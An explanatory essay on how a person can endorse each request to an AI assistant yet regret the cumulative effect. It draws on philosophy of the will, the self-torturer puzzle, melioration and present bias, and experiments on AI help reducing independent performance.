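# When each request to an AI is wanted and the cumulative effect is regretted

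## What is the pattern, and when is an AI said to do what a person wants?

AI assistants, the chatbots and coding tools that run on large language models, take requests one at a time, and a person can judge each answer as it arrives. The *cumulative effect* of using an assistant is what the whole series of requests does to the person, as distinct from what any one request does. Useful answers usually add up to something useful, but a person can want every answer, get what she asked for each time, and still end up with fewer skills or fewer friends than she meant to have, and regret it.

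In an invented case, a junior programmer starts her first job with an AI coding assistant. About twenty times a day she asks it for a finished piece of code, such as a function that reads dates or a query to the customer database. Over some 230 working days that comes to about 4,600 requests. She wants each one because the code will complete a task she has to close. The code is correct, and her reviewers have few complaints. Then she spends a week with a client whose security rules forbid AI tools, and she finds that she cannot write the date function and hardly knows how to begin. Yet she had always wanted to be able to work alone, which was a good part of why she took up programming. She never told the assistant this, because people don't usually mention their career hopes when they ask for a date function. When she reads back through the log, she regrets the year but cannot find any single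 request she should not have sent.

Her wish to be able to work alone is a *standing preference*, a lasting wish that is present whether or not she voices it in a given request. Four conditions make hers a case of the kind at issue:

1. Each request is sincere. Nobody tricked or pressured her into it, and she stood behind it when she made it.
2. The assistant carries out each request faithfully and well. It does not deceive her, sabotage the code or botch it.
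3. No single request does noticeable harm. Strike any one of them from the log and she is the same programmer.
4. The requests together produce a result that she regrets.

If any condition is missing, the case is a more familiar one. If the code had been full of bugs, she would have an ordinary complaint about a bad product. If she were a senior engineer moving into management, she might lose the same skill over the same 4,600 requests and not mind, having made a trade she is content with.

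The third condition rules out the single harmful request. Suppose she asks the assistant to clear a directory to free up space, and the directory holds the only copy of the customer records. She can point to the line in the log where things went wrong. The condition also rules out a gamble that goes badly, such as when she asks for help moving her savings into one company's shares, understands the odds, and loses the money. Her regret is real, though she may still think the bet was fair and regret only the outcome. But one decision carried the whole risk, and a careful friend could have seen the risk by looking at that decision alone. Her year of finished code contains no such decision.

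### Four forms the total can take

The programmer's case is first an example of *deskilling*, which means losing an ability, or failing to acquire it, because something else does the work. She mostly failed to acquire it. A translator who can no longer find the right idiom unaided after a year of correcting machine drafts has lost an ability she once had. Experiments have measured effects of this sort, and *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) treats deskilling as a harm that systems optimised for immediate helpfulness may cause to the people they assist.

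*Dependence* is being unable, or feeling unable, to manage without the AI. An office worker can be dependent without having lost any skill, if she writes good emails but will not send one until a chatbot has checked it. Other people lose a skill and don't become dependent, like the many who have forgotten long division and never miss it. The programmer has lost skill and is also dependent.

Both differ from trusting the machine too much. Researchers often study whether people rely on AI appropriately, which roughly means accepting its answers when they are right and rejecting them when they are wrong. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) points out that such studies, even when they follow people over time, may not show whether people keep their ability to reason independently. The programmer would pass any test of appropriate reliance, because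 the code was correct and she was right to accept it.

Users define dependence a little differently. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026) asked 290 people in the United States, aged 18 to 25 and using chatbots at least weekly, what dependence on AI meant to them. Respondents described it as a combination of chronic use, efficiency and delegation, which they said leads to weaker abilities and a sense of inadequacy. Seventy-four agreed that they were dependent themselves, but the respondents came from an internal newsletter for interns and the survey site Prolific, so this is not an estimate for young adults at large. These 74 did not score as dependent on existing questionnaires, which come mostly from clinical work on addiction. Milton and colleagues warn that applying the symptoms of substance use disorder to chatbot use risks labelling behaviour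 a disorder when it isn't one. A smaller result fits the programmer's case. The self-described dependents agreed more strongly than the other respondents that they used chatbots to improve their abilities, with a median of 5 against 4 on a five-point scale.

*Isolation* is a decline in a person's contact with other people. A man talks over each bad day with a chatbot, feels better each time, and notices after a year that he has stopped calling his sister. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) describes an extreme version, the "pseudosocial companion", in which a user is attached to chatbots as if they were real people and often puts them ahead of real relationships and responsibilities. *Ask ChatGPT* (2025) suggests a loop in which people turn to AI for friendship, which may deepen their loneliness and emotional dependence, which may lead them to withdraw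 further. This loop is a hypothesis about how isolation could grow, and the man's case counts as isolation whether or not the hypothesis is right.

The remaining form is *compulsive use*, use that continues although the person wants, or has tried, to cut it down. A student deletes the chatbot app on Sunday night and has it back by Tuesday. For a fuller description, *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (2025) turns to research on behavioural addiction and its six features:

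- salience, when the activity crowds out other thoughts
- mood modification
- tolerance, when it takes more of the activity to get the same effect
- withdrawal symptoms
- conflict with other people or with duties
- relapse

Compulsive use need not involve companionship. *The AI Genie Phenomenon* has a separate category, the "epistemic rabbit hole", for users who compulsively ask a chatbot one open-ended question after another. Use can also be heavy without being compulsive, as with the programmer, who made twenty requests a day but never tried to make fewer.

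### Wanting something and standing behind the want

An *endorsed request* is one that the person sincerely wants carried out and stands behind when making it. The definition needs both parts because people sometimes want things they do not stand behind, as often happens in compulsive use.

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave the best-known account of this gap in his 1971 article *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*. Lecture notes from Pomona College set out his definitions. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, and a person's will is the first-order desire that moves her to act. A second-order desire is a desire to have some first-order desire. It is a second-order volition if the person also wants that first-order desire to be her will. Frankfurt illustrates the difference with a doctor who treats addicts and would like to feel their craving in order to understand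 it, but does not want to act on it.

Frankfurt then describes three drug addicts with the same craving. The unwilling addict wants the drug and also wants to abstain. He wants to act on the second desire but acts on the first. Frankfurt writes that he can meaningfully claim to be moved by "a force other than his own". The wanton addict has no view about which of his desires he should act on. Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *Frankfurt's Theory* explains that the willing addict is glad of his craving and would do whatever was necessary to regain it if it faded.

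It would be a mistake to conclude that the unwilling addict does not really want the drug. A handout from MIT OpenCourseWare makes the point that she acts according to her desires whichever way she acts; the trouble is that her will is not the one she wants. The student who keeps reinstalling the app is in the same position on a smaller scale. At one in the morning he wants the next reply, and nobody reading his message would doubt it. He also wishes that this want did not run his evenings. His request is sincere, and he does not fully endorse it. (Not everything he types is like this. Some nights he just needs the train times.)

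Unlike the unwilling addict, the programmer doesn't want to stop wanting the date function when she asks for it. She minds what the habit did to her, once she sees it. She is closer to a smoker who minds the cough but doesn't mind wanting a cigarette. The unwilling addict suffers from what the philosopher T. M. Scanlon calls "a kind of internal unfreedom", which the programmer didn't feel on any of her 230 days.

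People can also have opinions about their second-order volitions, which raises the question, posed in the Pomona College notes, of why anyone should stop at the second order. Frankfurt changed his account several times, partly in reply to this worry. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy*, he appealed first to a person's "decisive commitments" and later to her satisfaction with her motives, meaning an absence of "restlessness or resistance" towards them. The later version is easier to apply to a request for help. The student at one in the morning is restless about what he is doing, but the programmer asking for her date function at ten is not, so her requests count as endorsed on this test too.

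The programmer still had her standing preference, even though no single request raised it. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, sort human preferences into short-term wants, instrumental goals, identity and values. Identity covers longer commitments, including preferences about which motives should govern one's actions, so Frankfurt's second-order volitions would belong there. Getting finished code served the programmer's short-term want for relief from a dull task and her instrumental goal of closing it. Her preference to be someone who can work alone is a matter of identity. Kanwal and Tran argue that AI systems influence how preferences develop over time, and that people should be able to endorse, on reflection, the course their values take.

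*Endorsement on reflection* is the approval a person would give after considering the relevant facts, including the cumulative effect. It can apply to a single request, a habit or a whole year. The programmer endorsed each request as she made it but never formed a view of the habit. When she finally considers the whole year, she does not approve of it.

### When an AI is trying to do what someone wants

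For the assistant's side of the exchange, the most useful definition comes from Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who once ran the language-model alignment team at OpenAI. In 2018 he proposed that an AI is aligned with its operator when it is trying to do what the operator wants it to do. He later called this *intent alignment*, as in a 2021 podcast interview with Daniel Filan. The operator is the *principal*, the person on whose behalf the AI acts, and here that is the programmer.

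Christiano defines alignment by motive. His model is a human assistant who tries as hard as possible to do what a person, H, wants, and he counts that assistant as aligned even if the work goes wrong. Learning more about H would make the assistant better at the job but not more aligned.

Christiano also specified that he meant the definition *de dicto* rather than *de re*, which are philosophers' terms for two ways of reading a phrase such as "what H wants". Suppose A goes to buy apples for H because it believes H likes them, when in fact H prefers oranges. Read *de re* ("about the thing"), the phrase refers to oranges, and A is not trying to get oranges. Read *de dicto* ("about what is said"), it means whatever H wants, so A is trying to do what H wants but has a false belief about what that is. A is therefore aligned under Christiano's definition.

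An aligned assistant can therefore make a good many mistakes. Christiano lists these:

- It may misunderstand an instruction, or be wrong about what H wants at a particular moment.
- It may not know some fact about the world, and so miss that an action has a bad side effect.
- It may not know enough about H's preferences to recognise that a side effect is bad.
- It may build an unaligned AI while attempting to build an aligned one.

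He also allows that an aligned assistant can make moral and psychological errors. But he expects it to try to find out what H prefers, and to decide whether to ask by weighing how much the decision matters to H, how confident it already is, and how annoying the question would be. It can misjudge this too, and not ask when it should.

Christiano called the definition extremely imprecise. It is unclear what "trying" means for an AI system, and he thought "what H wants" was even harder to define. In the programmer's case, that phrase has two plausible meanings, since she wants a date function this morning and has wanted for years to be able to write one. It is debatable whether the definition can handle this.

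An AI is *impact aligned* if its actions turn out well for those it serves. In *Clarifying inner alignment terminology* (2020), alignment researcher Evan Hubinger defines an agent as impact aligned if it takes no actions that humans would judge to be bad, problematic, dangerous or catastrophic.

Some writers prefer the term "outcome alignment" for much the same idea. A contributor to the forum thread *What term do people use for the definition of alignment* distinguishes between an AI's intentions matching what is good and its causal effects doing so. An assistant can have either without the other. The assistant that brings apples to someone who loves oranges means well but gets it wrong, while a careless one that grabs the nearest bag might happen to bring oranges.

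## How can every request be worth making and the total not worth having?

The programmer in the invented case endorsed each of her 4,600 requests but regrets their cumulative effect over the year. Suppose one number measures how well off she is, all things considered, after each request. The change over the year is then the sum of 4,600 small changes, so if each one is a gain, the total is too. If the year left her worse off, then either some requests were losses that looked like gains, or no single number can measure how well off she is.

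Philosophers have argued about this since 1990, mostly through an example about electric shocks. Psychologists and economists have worked more on how people can mistake a loss for a gain, and their models are closer to the programmer's year. The shock example is the purer case, because the person receiving the shocks knows from the start exactly what they will lead to.

### The self-torturer

The philosopher Warren Quinn (1990), in *The puzzle of the self-torturer*, imagined a man who agrees to wear a medical device that passes an electric current through his body. A dial on the device has 1,001 settings, from 0 (off) to 1,000. The terms are these:

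1. Each week he may leave the dial where it is or turn it up by one setting.
2. Each turn earns him $10,000.
3. He may never turn the dial down, and he wears the device for good.
4. At the start of each week he may try out and compare any settings he likes, after which the dial goes back to where it was.

The steps are so small that he cannot feel the difference between neighbouring settings. So whatever the setting, he prefers the next one up, where he feels no worse and has $10,000 more. But at setting 1,000 he is in agony, and he would give back all $10 million to return to 0.

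His preferences are circular. He prefers 1 to 0, 2 to 1 and so on up to 1,000, but he also prefers 0 to 1,000. Rational choice theory, the standard account in economics, requires preferences to be *transitive*, meaning that someone who prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C. On that theory, the man is irrational and should revise his preferences. Quinn thought this conclusion was too hasty, because each preference looks like one most sensible people would share.

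In *The Problem of Self-Torture*, White (2015) applies the same reasoning to a doughnut shop on the way to the train. Each doughnut would be a pleasure and would make practically no difference to his weight, health or bank account, however many he has already eaten.

Unlike the self-torturer, the programmer can undo the cumulative effect by practising, though it would take work. She also couldn't experience the end of the year in advance, whereas he knows in the first week what setting 1,000 is like.

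### Making a plan and keeping to it

Quinn's own solution is for the man to plan his stopping point before he starts, by comparing settings far enough apart for him to feel the difference and picking one he is happy with. When he gets there, he will still prefer the next setting up. But he foresaw that preference when he made the plan, and Quinn held that a person who correctly anticipated all the facts should keep to a reasonable plan.

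The philosopher Erik Carlson proposed that the man should stop at the highest setting he prefers to every lower one. If he can't tell which setting that is, he should compare only settings far enough apart for him to have a clear preference. In White's illustration, he considers 0, 50, 100 and so on. He prefers 300 to every lower setting in that series but doesn't prefer 350 to all the settings below it, so he plans to stop at 300.

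Tenenbaum and Raffman, in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, doubt that a plan can bind anyone this tightly. Suppose a woman plans to stop at 25, changes her mind, and stops at 26. She has more money, she feels the same, and she prefers 26 to 25, so it is hard to see what she did wrong. The philosopher Michael Bratman answers that if she breaks this plan, she has little reason to think she will keep the next one, so she should expect to continue to the end and regret it. Tenenbaum and Raffman reply that some people may be like that, but a rational person has every reason to stop short of agony whether or not she kept her first plan.

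White has a simpler objection. A man who never makes a plan might assume he'll stop before the pain gets too bad, take the money every week, and end up at 1,000. He has broken no plan, but he has surely gone wrong somewhere. White therefore drops the requirement that the plan exist. The man may turn the dial only if that turn could have been a step in a plan that was reasonable at the outset. No reasonable plan goes to 1,000, so at some point turning the dial becomes a mistake, even if he never made a plan.

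This version of the rule is the one to test on the programmer, because she never planned anything either. Given what she wanted from the job, it would have been foolish to plan, on her first day, to ask for 4,600 pieces of finished code and write none herself. But White applies his rule only to people who knew, or should have known, enough to make such a plan and to see that some of the available plans were bad. A junior programmer may well not know how getting finished code for a year will affect her skills. If she could not have been expected to know, she made no mistake under the rule, even though she regrets the result.

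### Whether the steps are really free

*Self torture and group beneficence* (Arntzenius and McCarthy, 1997) disputes the assumption, accepted by Quinn and everyone else discussed so far, that a single turn of the dial does no harm. In its version of the case, the self-torturer tries the settings many times in different orders and labels each experience "not painful", "slightly painful", "moderately painful" and so on. She is then told how often she used each label at each setting. Because the first and last settings clearly differ, the counts must differ between some neighbouring settings. For example, she might have called one setting moderately painful 3.7% of the time and the next one 4%. She can't feel this difference on any one occasion, but it is evidence that she should expect more pain at the higher setting, and she ought to weigh that against the money.

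Voorhoeve and Binmore (2005), in *Transitivity, the Sorites Paradox, and Similarity-Based Decision-Making*, argue by contradiction that such a shift must exist. If setting 0 feels like nothing, and each setting feels exactly like the one before it, then setting 1,000 also feels like nothing. But 1,000 is agony, so at least one step must change how often she is in pain, however small the steps are. This doesn't require sharp senses. A meter that shows only whole kilovolts is crude, but if someone raises the voltage in tiny steps, one of those steps will move the reading from 0 to 1.

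Some turns therefore do some harm, although perhaps far less than $10,000 is worth. Voorhoeve and Binmore explain why people treat such a small harm as none at all. When people compare options that have several features, they often ignore any feature on which the options look alike and decide on the rest. The psychologist Amos Tversky showed that this shortcut can produce circular preferences. Suppose three people apply for a job. Ann scores 2 for intelligence and 6 for experience, Bea scores 3 and 4, and Cat scores 4 and 2. The employer cares most about intelligence but ignores a one-point difference in it. He prefers Ann to Bea and Bea to Cat because of their experience, but prefers Cat to Ann because Cat is more intelligent. When Tversky told people in his experiments that their choices were circular, they typically thought they had made a mistake.

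Each week the self-torturer compares two neighbouring settings. The pains feel alike, so she ignores them and takes the larger sum of money. Voorhoeve and Binmore suggest that she compare each setting with 0 instead of with its neighbour. For the programmer, this would mean comparing what she can do this month with what she could do when she started, because she will never see a difference from one day to the next.

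Tenenbaum and Raffman don't think hidden harms are the whole problem, and they use smoking as an example. Many smokers want the next cigarette but think the combined pleasures of smoking are not worth the disease. On the *incremental* hypothesis, each cigarette does a little damage and the damage builds up, so a smoker who counts it properly can find a point at which the next cigarette stops being worth it. On the *stochastic* hypothesis, each cigarette carries the same small, independent chance of causing a relevant mutation. The thousandth cigarette then offers the same pleasure at the same risk as the first, and on the orthodox theory a smoker with stable tastes must either accept every cigarette or refuse them all. Tenenbaum and Raffman find this hard to believe, since it seems perfectly rational to smoke a few cigarettes and then quit.

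Some invented figures show how the risk grows. If each cigarette has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing cancer, a person who smokes twenty a day for forty years smokes 292,000 of them and has about a 95% chance of getting cancer from smoking.

The example counts against the view that there must always be a tipping point. It gives less support to the smoker who finds every cigarette worth its risk but a lifetime of smoking not worth it. The lifetime chance of cancer cannot be greater than the sum of the chances from each cigarette. So if the pleasures add up, and each one outweighs its own small risk, then together they outweigh the whole risk. A smoker who disagrees has probably rounded 1 in 100,000 down to zero, the shortcut Voorhoeve and Binmore describe.

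### Projects with no decisive step

Tenenbaum and Raffman begin their positive proposal with what they call *vague projects*, such as writing a good book. The project takes many small actions, and no particular one is necessary. The writer can spend another five minutes with the Sunday newspaper and still finish the book, but if she does so every time she would rather be reading the newspaper, she will never finish it. They conclude that a whole pattern of action can be irrational although no single action in it is, and they call this "top-down irrationality".

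Living a life fairly free of pain is a vague project, and so is making enough money. A rational self-torturer has to complete both acceptably, which gives her permission to refuse the $10,000 at some point, even though taking it would be the better choice if she considered only that week. No formula tells her when. Tenenbaum and Raffman compare her to someone who takes a break from an important memo to surf the web. One more second of surfing never prevents the memo from getting done, and people simply stop in time. (Readers may have less confidence in this than the two philosophers do.)

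Being able to work alone is also a vague project. No particular date function is essential to it, but the programmer has to write enough of them herself. There may therefore be no single request she should have left out, which would explain why she can read the whole log without finding one.

White objects that the permission is too loose. Suppose a nuclear power plant near a philosopher's office starts to leak and the authorities advise people to leave. Writing his article is one of the philosopher's vague projects, but that obviously doesn't entitle him to stay and work on it. Tenenbaum and Raffman accept that there are such exceptions. But White thinks they don't explain why refusing the $10,000 is different, since it also gives up a definite benefit for an action that makes no difference by itself.

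### The paradox of the heap

*Tenenbaum and Raffman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*, by Elson, defends the orthodox theory. The *sorites*, or paradox of the heap, starts from the premise that taking one grain from a heap of sand always leaves a heap. Applied enough times, this premise implies that five grains are a heap, which is absurd. Most theories of vagueness conclude that the premise is false for some number of grains, although that number is unknowable or indeterminate. Elson thinks that "one more turn is always worth it" is false in the same way.

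Elson first shows this with a shepherd who wants to build a cairn, a pile of stones that marks a path, before nightfall. One stone more or less never seems to decide whether a pile is a cairn, so it never seems to matter if the shepherd puts off starting for the time it takes to fetch one stone. By this reasoning, he never starts. In Elson's more exact version, a cairn has 15 stones, each stone takes half an hour to move, and there are ten hours of daylight. The shepherd would rather watch television, so he should watch for two and a half hours and then begin. If he waits any longer, he won't finish the cairn by nightfall. He would be right to think "one more episode won't matter" about every episode except the one that takes him past that point.

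For the self-torturer, Elson supposes that the money at setting *n* is worth 5*n* units and that the pain costs about 1.333 to the power *n*. Each turn adds the same amount of money and about a third more pain. His formula gives these figures:

| Setting | Value of money | Cost of pain | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25 | 4.2 | 20.8 |
| 9 | 45 | 13.3 | 31.7 |
| 10 | 50 | 17.7 | 32.3 |
| 11 | 55 | 23.6 | 31.4 |
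| 15 | 75 | 74.6 | 0.4 |
| 16 | 80 | 99.4 | −19.4 |
| 20 | 100 | 313.8 | −213.8 |

The turn from 9 to 10 brings 5 units of money for 4.4 units of extra pain, so it pays. The turn from 10 to 11 brings 5 for 5.9, so it doesn't, and no later turn does either. A chooser who prices each turn correctly stops at 10. From 16 on, she is worse off than if she had never started. (The formula gives one unit of pain at setting 0, where there should be none, but this changes neither result.)

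The settings from 11 to 15 are easy to overlook. Each turn in that range leaves her worse off than the one before, but still better off than at the start. If she checks only whether she is better off than when she began, the answer will still be yes at setting 15, five turns too late. By setting 16 she has made six separate mistakes, one for each turn past 10.

Real preferences are less exact than this, so on Elson's account the peak at 10 spreads into a range where it is unclear whether the next turn is worth it. She should stop somewhere in that range, and it doesn't much matter where.

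Tenenbaum and Raffman had considered the paradox of the heap and set it aside. They said the self-torturer asks at each step whether a little more pain is worth the money, not where bearable pain becomes unbearable. Elson replies that weighing pain against money can be vague too, so the paradox arises for "maximises utility" just as it does for "heap".

Much of the disagreement is about whether she should accept a single turn offered late in the series, with no others to follow. Tenenbaum and Raffman think she should. They describe a man with chronic back pain who can have $100,000 for one injection that will make his back worse by an amount he can't detect. Surely he may accept. In Elson's model, though, a person at 15 who accepts one more turn gains 5 units and loses about 25, whether or not another offer follows. If the extra pain is undetectable, the intuition about the back patient is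 very hard to give up. Elson more or less concedes this. He sets undetectable steps aside as a problem for every view, and says that neither he nor anyone else has a full account of the puzzle.

### Judging the whole series

Andreou (2015), in *The real puzzle of the self-torturer*, argues against the usual, misleading description of the problem, in which a series of rational choices takes the man somewhere worse than where he began. When preferences run in a circle, every option is worse than some other option, so being worse than the start cannot by itself be what is wrong with setting 1,000.

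Her solution, developed in the 2023 book *Choosing Well*, is that people sort options into categories such as poor, good and great, as well as ranking them against each other. Thoma (2024), in *Preferences*, sets out the resulting rule that, unless something unexpected happens, a series of choices should not leave a person in a lower category than she could have reached. The rule has to apply to the whole series because the boundaries between categories are vague, and no single turn takes the self-torturer from a clearly good setting to a merely acceptable one. The programmer would call being able to work alone good and being unable to write a date function poor, and no single request in her log took her from one to the other.

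Thoma agrees that rationality can apply to a series of choices but doubts that the categories are needed. Comparisons alone may be enough if one looks at all of them. For example, setting 20 is better than setting 1,000, and it is also better than every setting that 1,000 is better than, so there is no reason to end at 1,000 when 20 was available. Thoma adds that a preference can misrepresent what a person cares about, as the programmer's preference for the finished code may have done every morning.

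In Tenenbaum and Raffman's variant, the self-torturer has amnesia. He forgets every earlier turn, believes his pain comes from an accident, and doesn't expect another offer. He takes the money each time and ends in agony, but each choice was reasonable given that he didn't know it was part of a series. Someone who judges an AI one request at a time lacks the same information.

### When one request changes the value of the next

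The self-torturer's steps are troubling even if taking one doesn't change the value of the next offer. But requests to an assistant often affect one another. Each function the assistant writes for the programmer leaves her slightly less able to write the next one herself, or to tell whether the assistant's version suits her purpose. Her case is therefore less paradoxical than the self-torturer's, and probably more common.

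*Melioration* is psychologists' term for picking whichever option is more rewarding at the moment and ignoring how the choice affects later rewards. Herrnstein and Prelec (1991), in *Melioration*, apply the idea to choices that people spread over a long time, such as how often to exercise, how much to save or how hard to work. They observe that people complain about these choices most. Their theory implies that people can reliably make worse choices of this kind than they need to, by their own preferences, and put too much into activities that work like an addiction.

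Herrnstein, Loewenstein and colleagues (1993), in *Utility Maximization and Melioration*, call the ignored effect an *internality*. Whereas an externality harms other people, an internality is a harm that a person does to herself without giving it proper weight. Their example is a workaholic who keeps adding hours and underestimates what this does to his family life. As evenings at home get worse, work looks better by comparison, so he works more.

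They also report an earlier experiment that reduces the problem to two keys. Whenever a light came on, a player pressed either key, earned two cents, and waited for the light to come on again. The wait was always two seconds shorter after key 1 than after key 2, but both waits grew longer the more often the player had chosen key 1 in the last ten presses. To earn the most in ten minutes, a player had to press key 2 practically every time. A player who always pressed key 1 earned 67% as much. After 100 practice presses, none of the 17 players found the best strategy. All but one pressed key 1 more often than key 2, and more than 40% of them pressed it at least nine times out of ten.

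Nobody had told the players how the waits worked, so ignorance alone could explain the result. In new experiments, Herrnstein and colleagues found that explicit instructions on how to earn the most reduced the tendency but did not remove it. People also did worse when the effect of a choice was spread over more later choices. This second result is more worrying for AI use, where the effect of a request may be spread over months.

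### A worked example

These numbers are invented to illustrate the mechanism. Let *x* be the share of the programmer's last 1,000 tasks that she delegated to the assistant. Asking for the next piece of code is worth 10 − 6*x* to her, and writing it herself is worth 7 − 6*x*. Lost practice reduces the value of both options by 6*x*, because she writes code more slowly than she would have and is worse at saying what she needs and understanding what comes back.

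Asking always wins by 3, whatever *x* is. If she keeps delegating the same share *x* of her work, the average value of a task is

*x*(10 − 6*x*) + (1 − *x*)(7 − 6*x*) = 7 − 3*x*.

So if she never asks, her tasks are worth 7 on average, and if she always asks they are worth 4.

Suppose she starts from zero and asks every time, twenty times a day. The first request is worth 10, compared with 7 for a task before she had the assistant. After 500 requests, or five weeks, *x* is one half and a request is worth only 7, but she is still well ahead overall because the earlier requests were worth more. After about 1,000 requests, or ten weeks, she has lost everything she gained, and each task from then on is worth 4. If she now writes something herself, as she did during her week at the client's office, it is worth 1. Asking is still better by 3, so she goes back to it when she returns.

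Herrnstein and Prelec call this kind of descent the "primrose path". It is pleasant at first, and at every point the next step is better than leaving the path.

The loss can be traced to single requests. One more request raises *x* by a thousandth for the next 1,000 tasks and lowers the value of each by 0.006, which nobody would notice. Over 1,000 tasks, this adds up to 6, which is the request's *later cost*, the value it takes away from later tasks. The request's immediate gain is 3. So the arithmetic at the start of this discussion still holds. Every request was a net loss, but it looked like a gain because the later cost fell on other tasks.

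If the later cost is 2 instead of 6, each request still has an immediate gain of 3, but the average becomes 7 + *x*. She then does best by always asking, which makes tasks worth 8. In general, if a request has an immediate gain *g* and a later cost *c*, the average is 7 + (*g* − *c*)*x*, so the total is not worth having when *c* is greater than *g*.

How often she asks therefore doesn't show whether asking is bad for her. At 4,600 requests a year she may be at 4 or at 8, and the only way to tell is to measure the later harm. If she learned something from reading the finished code, *c* would be smaller and could be negative. The example also assumes that every request does her the same harm. Presumably a request for a train timetable does little or no later harm, and neither does the last piece of code she asks for before she retires.

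### Why people leave the later cost out

Let *w* be the weight a person gives the later loss when deciding, from 0 if she ignores it to 1 if she counts it fully. Herrnstein and colleagues use the same kind of index, with melioration at 0 and full maximisation at 1. In the example, the programmer asks when 3 is greater than 6*w*, that is, when *w* is below one half.

The weight can be 0 because she doesn't know about the later harm. In *Melioration as rational choice*, Sims, Neth and colleagues (2013) describe melioration as a short-sighted tendency to choose whatever has the higher local rate of reward, but argue that it may be sensible for someone who has to learn by trial and error how her choices affect what comes later. Someone in her first year with a new tool seems to be in that position.

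In *present bias*, by contrast, the person knows about the later drawback but gives extra weight to whatever happens now. The psychiatrist George Ainslie points to scores of experiments in which people prefer a larger, later reward while both rewards are far off, but switch to a smaller, sooner one as the two get closer. People did not switch when experimenters paid them small sums of money within one session, but they did when the reward was relief from a loud noise, or when the delays ran to weeks, months or years.

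Suppose the programmer counts everything beyond the present task at 40% of its value. On Sunday she thinks about Monday's first request. Its gain of 3 and its later loss of 6 are both in the future, so they count as 1.2 and 2.4, and she resolves to write that function herself. On Monday morning the gain is immediate and counts as 3, while the later loss still counts as 2.4, so she asks the AI. That evening she makes the same resolution for Tuesday. The student who deletes his chatbot app on Sunday and has it back by Tuesday may be weighing gains and losses in the same way. Researchers have measured self-control problems of this sort in people's use of phones and social media.

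If she gives later harm only 40% of its full weight, she makes requests that leave her worse off when that harm is between 3 and 7.5. Below 3, asking is good for her anyway. Above 7.5, the harm outweighs the gain even at 40%, so she stops. People with this bias may therefore be more likely to avoid a ruinous habit than a moderately bad one.

The economists Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy offered a dissenting model in *A Theory of Rational Addiction* (1988). Their addict foresees that consuming more today will strengthen her desire tomorrow and lower her later well-being, and she takes this into account when choosing the path she prefers for her life as a whole. In the worked example, she would be a programmer who cares so little about the future that a later loss of 6 always counts for less than 3, whether she considers it on Sunday or on Monday. She keeps asking even though she knows what a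 year of it will do. She may dislike the position she ends up in, but she would make the same choices again and would gain nothing from a lock on the app.

Some heavy users surely are like this. The senior engineer who let her coding skills go as she moved into management knew what she was giving up. But the model doesn't easily explain people who pay to have a choice taken away from them, or who keep deleting the same app. *Addiction, Cognition, and the Visceral Brain* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2002) offers an alternative in which consumption can simply be a mistake. Cues in a person's surroundings trigger a state in which her brain represents the decision incompletely, so she chooses as if some of the consequences did not exist, even though her preferences have not changed. For someone used to asking an AI, the cue might be as simple as a blank file.

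### Telling the causes apart

The same log of 4,600 requests could have several causes. One way to distinguish them would be to show the programmer her running total and its effects on her, then see how she responds.

She might be surprised. If she knew that skills need practice but each request weakened hers too little to notice, comparing March with her first month is enough to show her the decline. If she never considered the effect on her skills, the comparison won't be enough. She may see that she has got worse and blame tiredness or harder tasks, like the players who saw their waits grow longer and went on pressing key 1. Somebody has to tell her that the requests are connected to the decline, and the experiments with explicit instructions suggest that telling her will help only in part.

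If she discounts the later cost, nothing on the page will surprise her. She will agree with all of it and decide to write the next function herself, then ask the AI for it on Tuesday anyway. More information won't change this, but an arrangement she makes on Sunday and can't undo on Tuesday might. The addict in Becker and Murphy's model wouldn't be surprised either, but would turn down the arrangement.

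The remaining possibility is that no single request causes the harm. In that case she understands the total, wants to change it and has the self-control to do so, but she can't say which request to drop, because dropping any one of them would make no difference to her ability to work alone. She can instead adopt a rule about the whole series, such as not asking for finished code before lunch, and she will have to keep to it even on mornings when one exception would do no harm. Tenenbaum and Raffman, and also Andreou, think such cases are real. If Elson is right, some request in the series was already not worth making, but she can't find out which.

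## Does repeated help from AI wear away skills?

In the worked example, whether the programmer gained or lost by asking depended on how much harm a request did later. That harm is hard to measure over a year of real work, so researchers have given people AI help for a few minutes, weeks or months and then tested what they could do alone. People who took finished answers often did worse than people who had no help, while those who asked for explanations often did no worse. In one experiment, students who used AI mostly for explanations learned more.

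### Fifteen minutes of fractions

Grace Liu of Carnegie Mellon University and her colleagues report three randomised experiments with 1,222 people in the United States in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*. In the first, 354 people received 15 fraction problems, and a randomly chosen group had OpenAI's GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12. The researchers had already given the model every problem and solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The researchers then removed the sidebar without warning, and everyone did the last three problems alone.

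Pay did not depend on the score, and a wrong answer carried no penalty. Participants could skip problems, and the researchers took skipping as a sign of giving up. On the last three problems, the AI group solved 57% and skipped 20%. The control group, who had worked alone throughout, solved 74% and skipped 11%.

Part of this gap may come from how the researchers excluded participants. They kept only people who had solved at least three of the first 12 problems. Someone who can't do fractions will fail that test alone but can pass it with GPT-5. The exclusions removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group and only 6 of the 191 in the AI group, so the AI group probably kept more people who were already weak at fractions.

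The second experiment, with 667 people, dealt with this problem. Everyone first attempted three easy problems without help, and the researchers used the results to decide whom to exclude. The control group also had a sidebar, which showed solutions to the easy problems and was removed when the AI group lost access to the AI. This time the AI group solved 71% of the last three problems and the control group 77%, a gap about a third the size of the earlier one. The AI group skipped 10% and the control group 7%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

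The third experiment used reading questions from practice material for the SAT, a US college entrance test. The 201 participants answered five questions with or without AI and then three alone. On those three, the AI group got 76% right and the control group 89%. The AI group skipped 8% and the control group 1%. (The researchers counted any answer given in under five seconds as a skip, because nobody can read the passage that fast.)

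The AI group had probably missed some practice or was trying less hard, since people don't forget how to subtract fractions in 15 minutes. Grace Liu and colleagues suggest that seeing an AI finish in seconds changes how long people think a task should take. Working alone then feels like more effort, which makes asking the AI again more tempting. They also suggest that people who never struggle with a problem don't find out what they are capable of.

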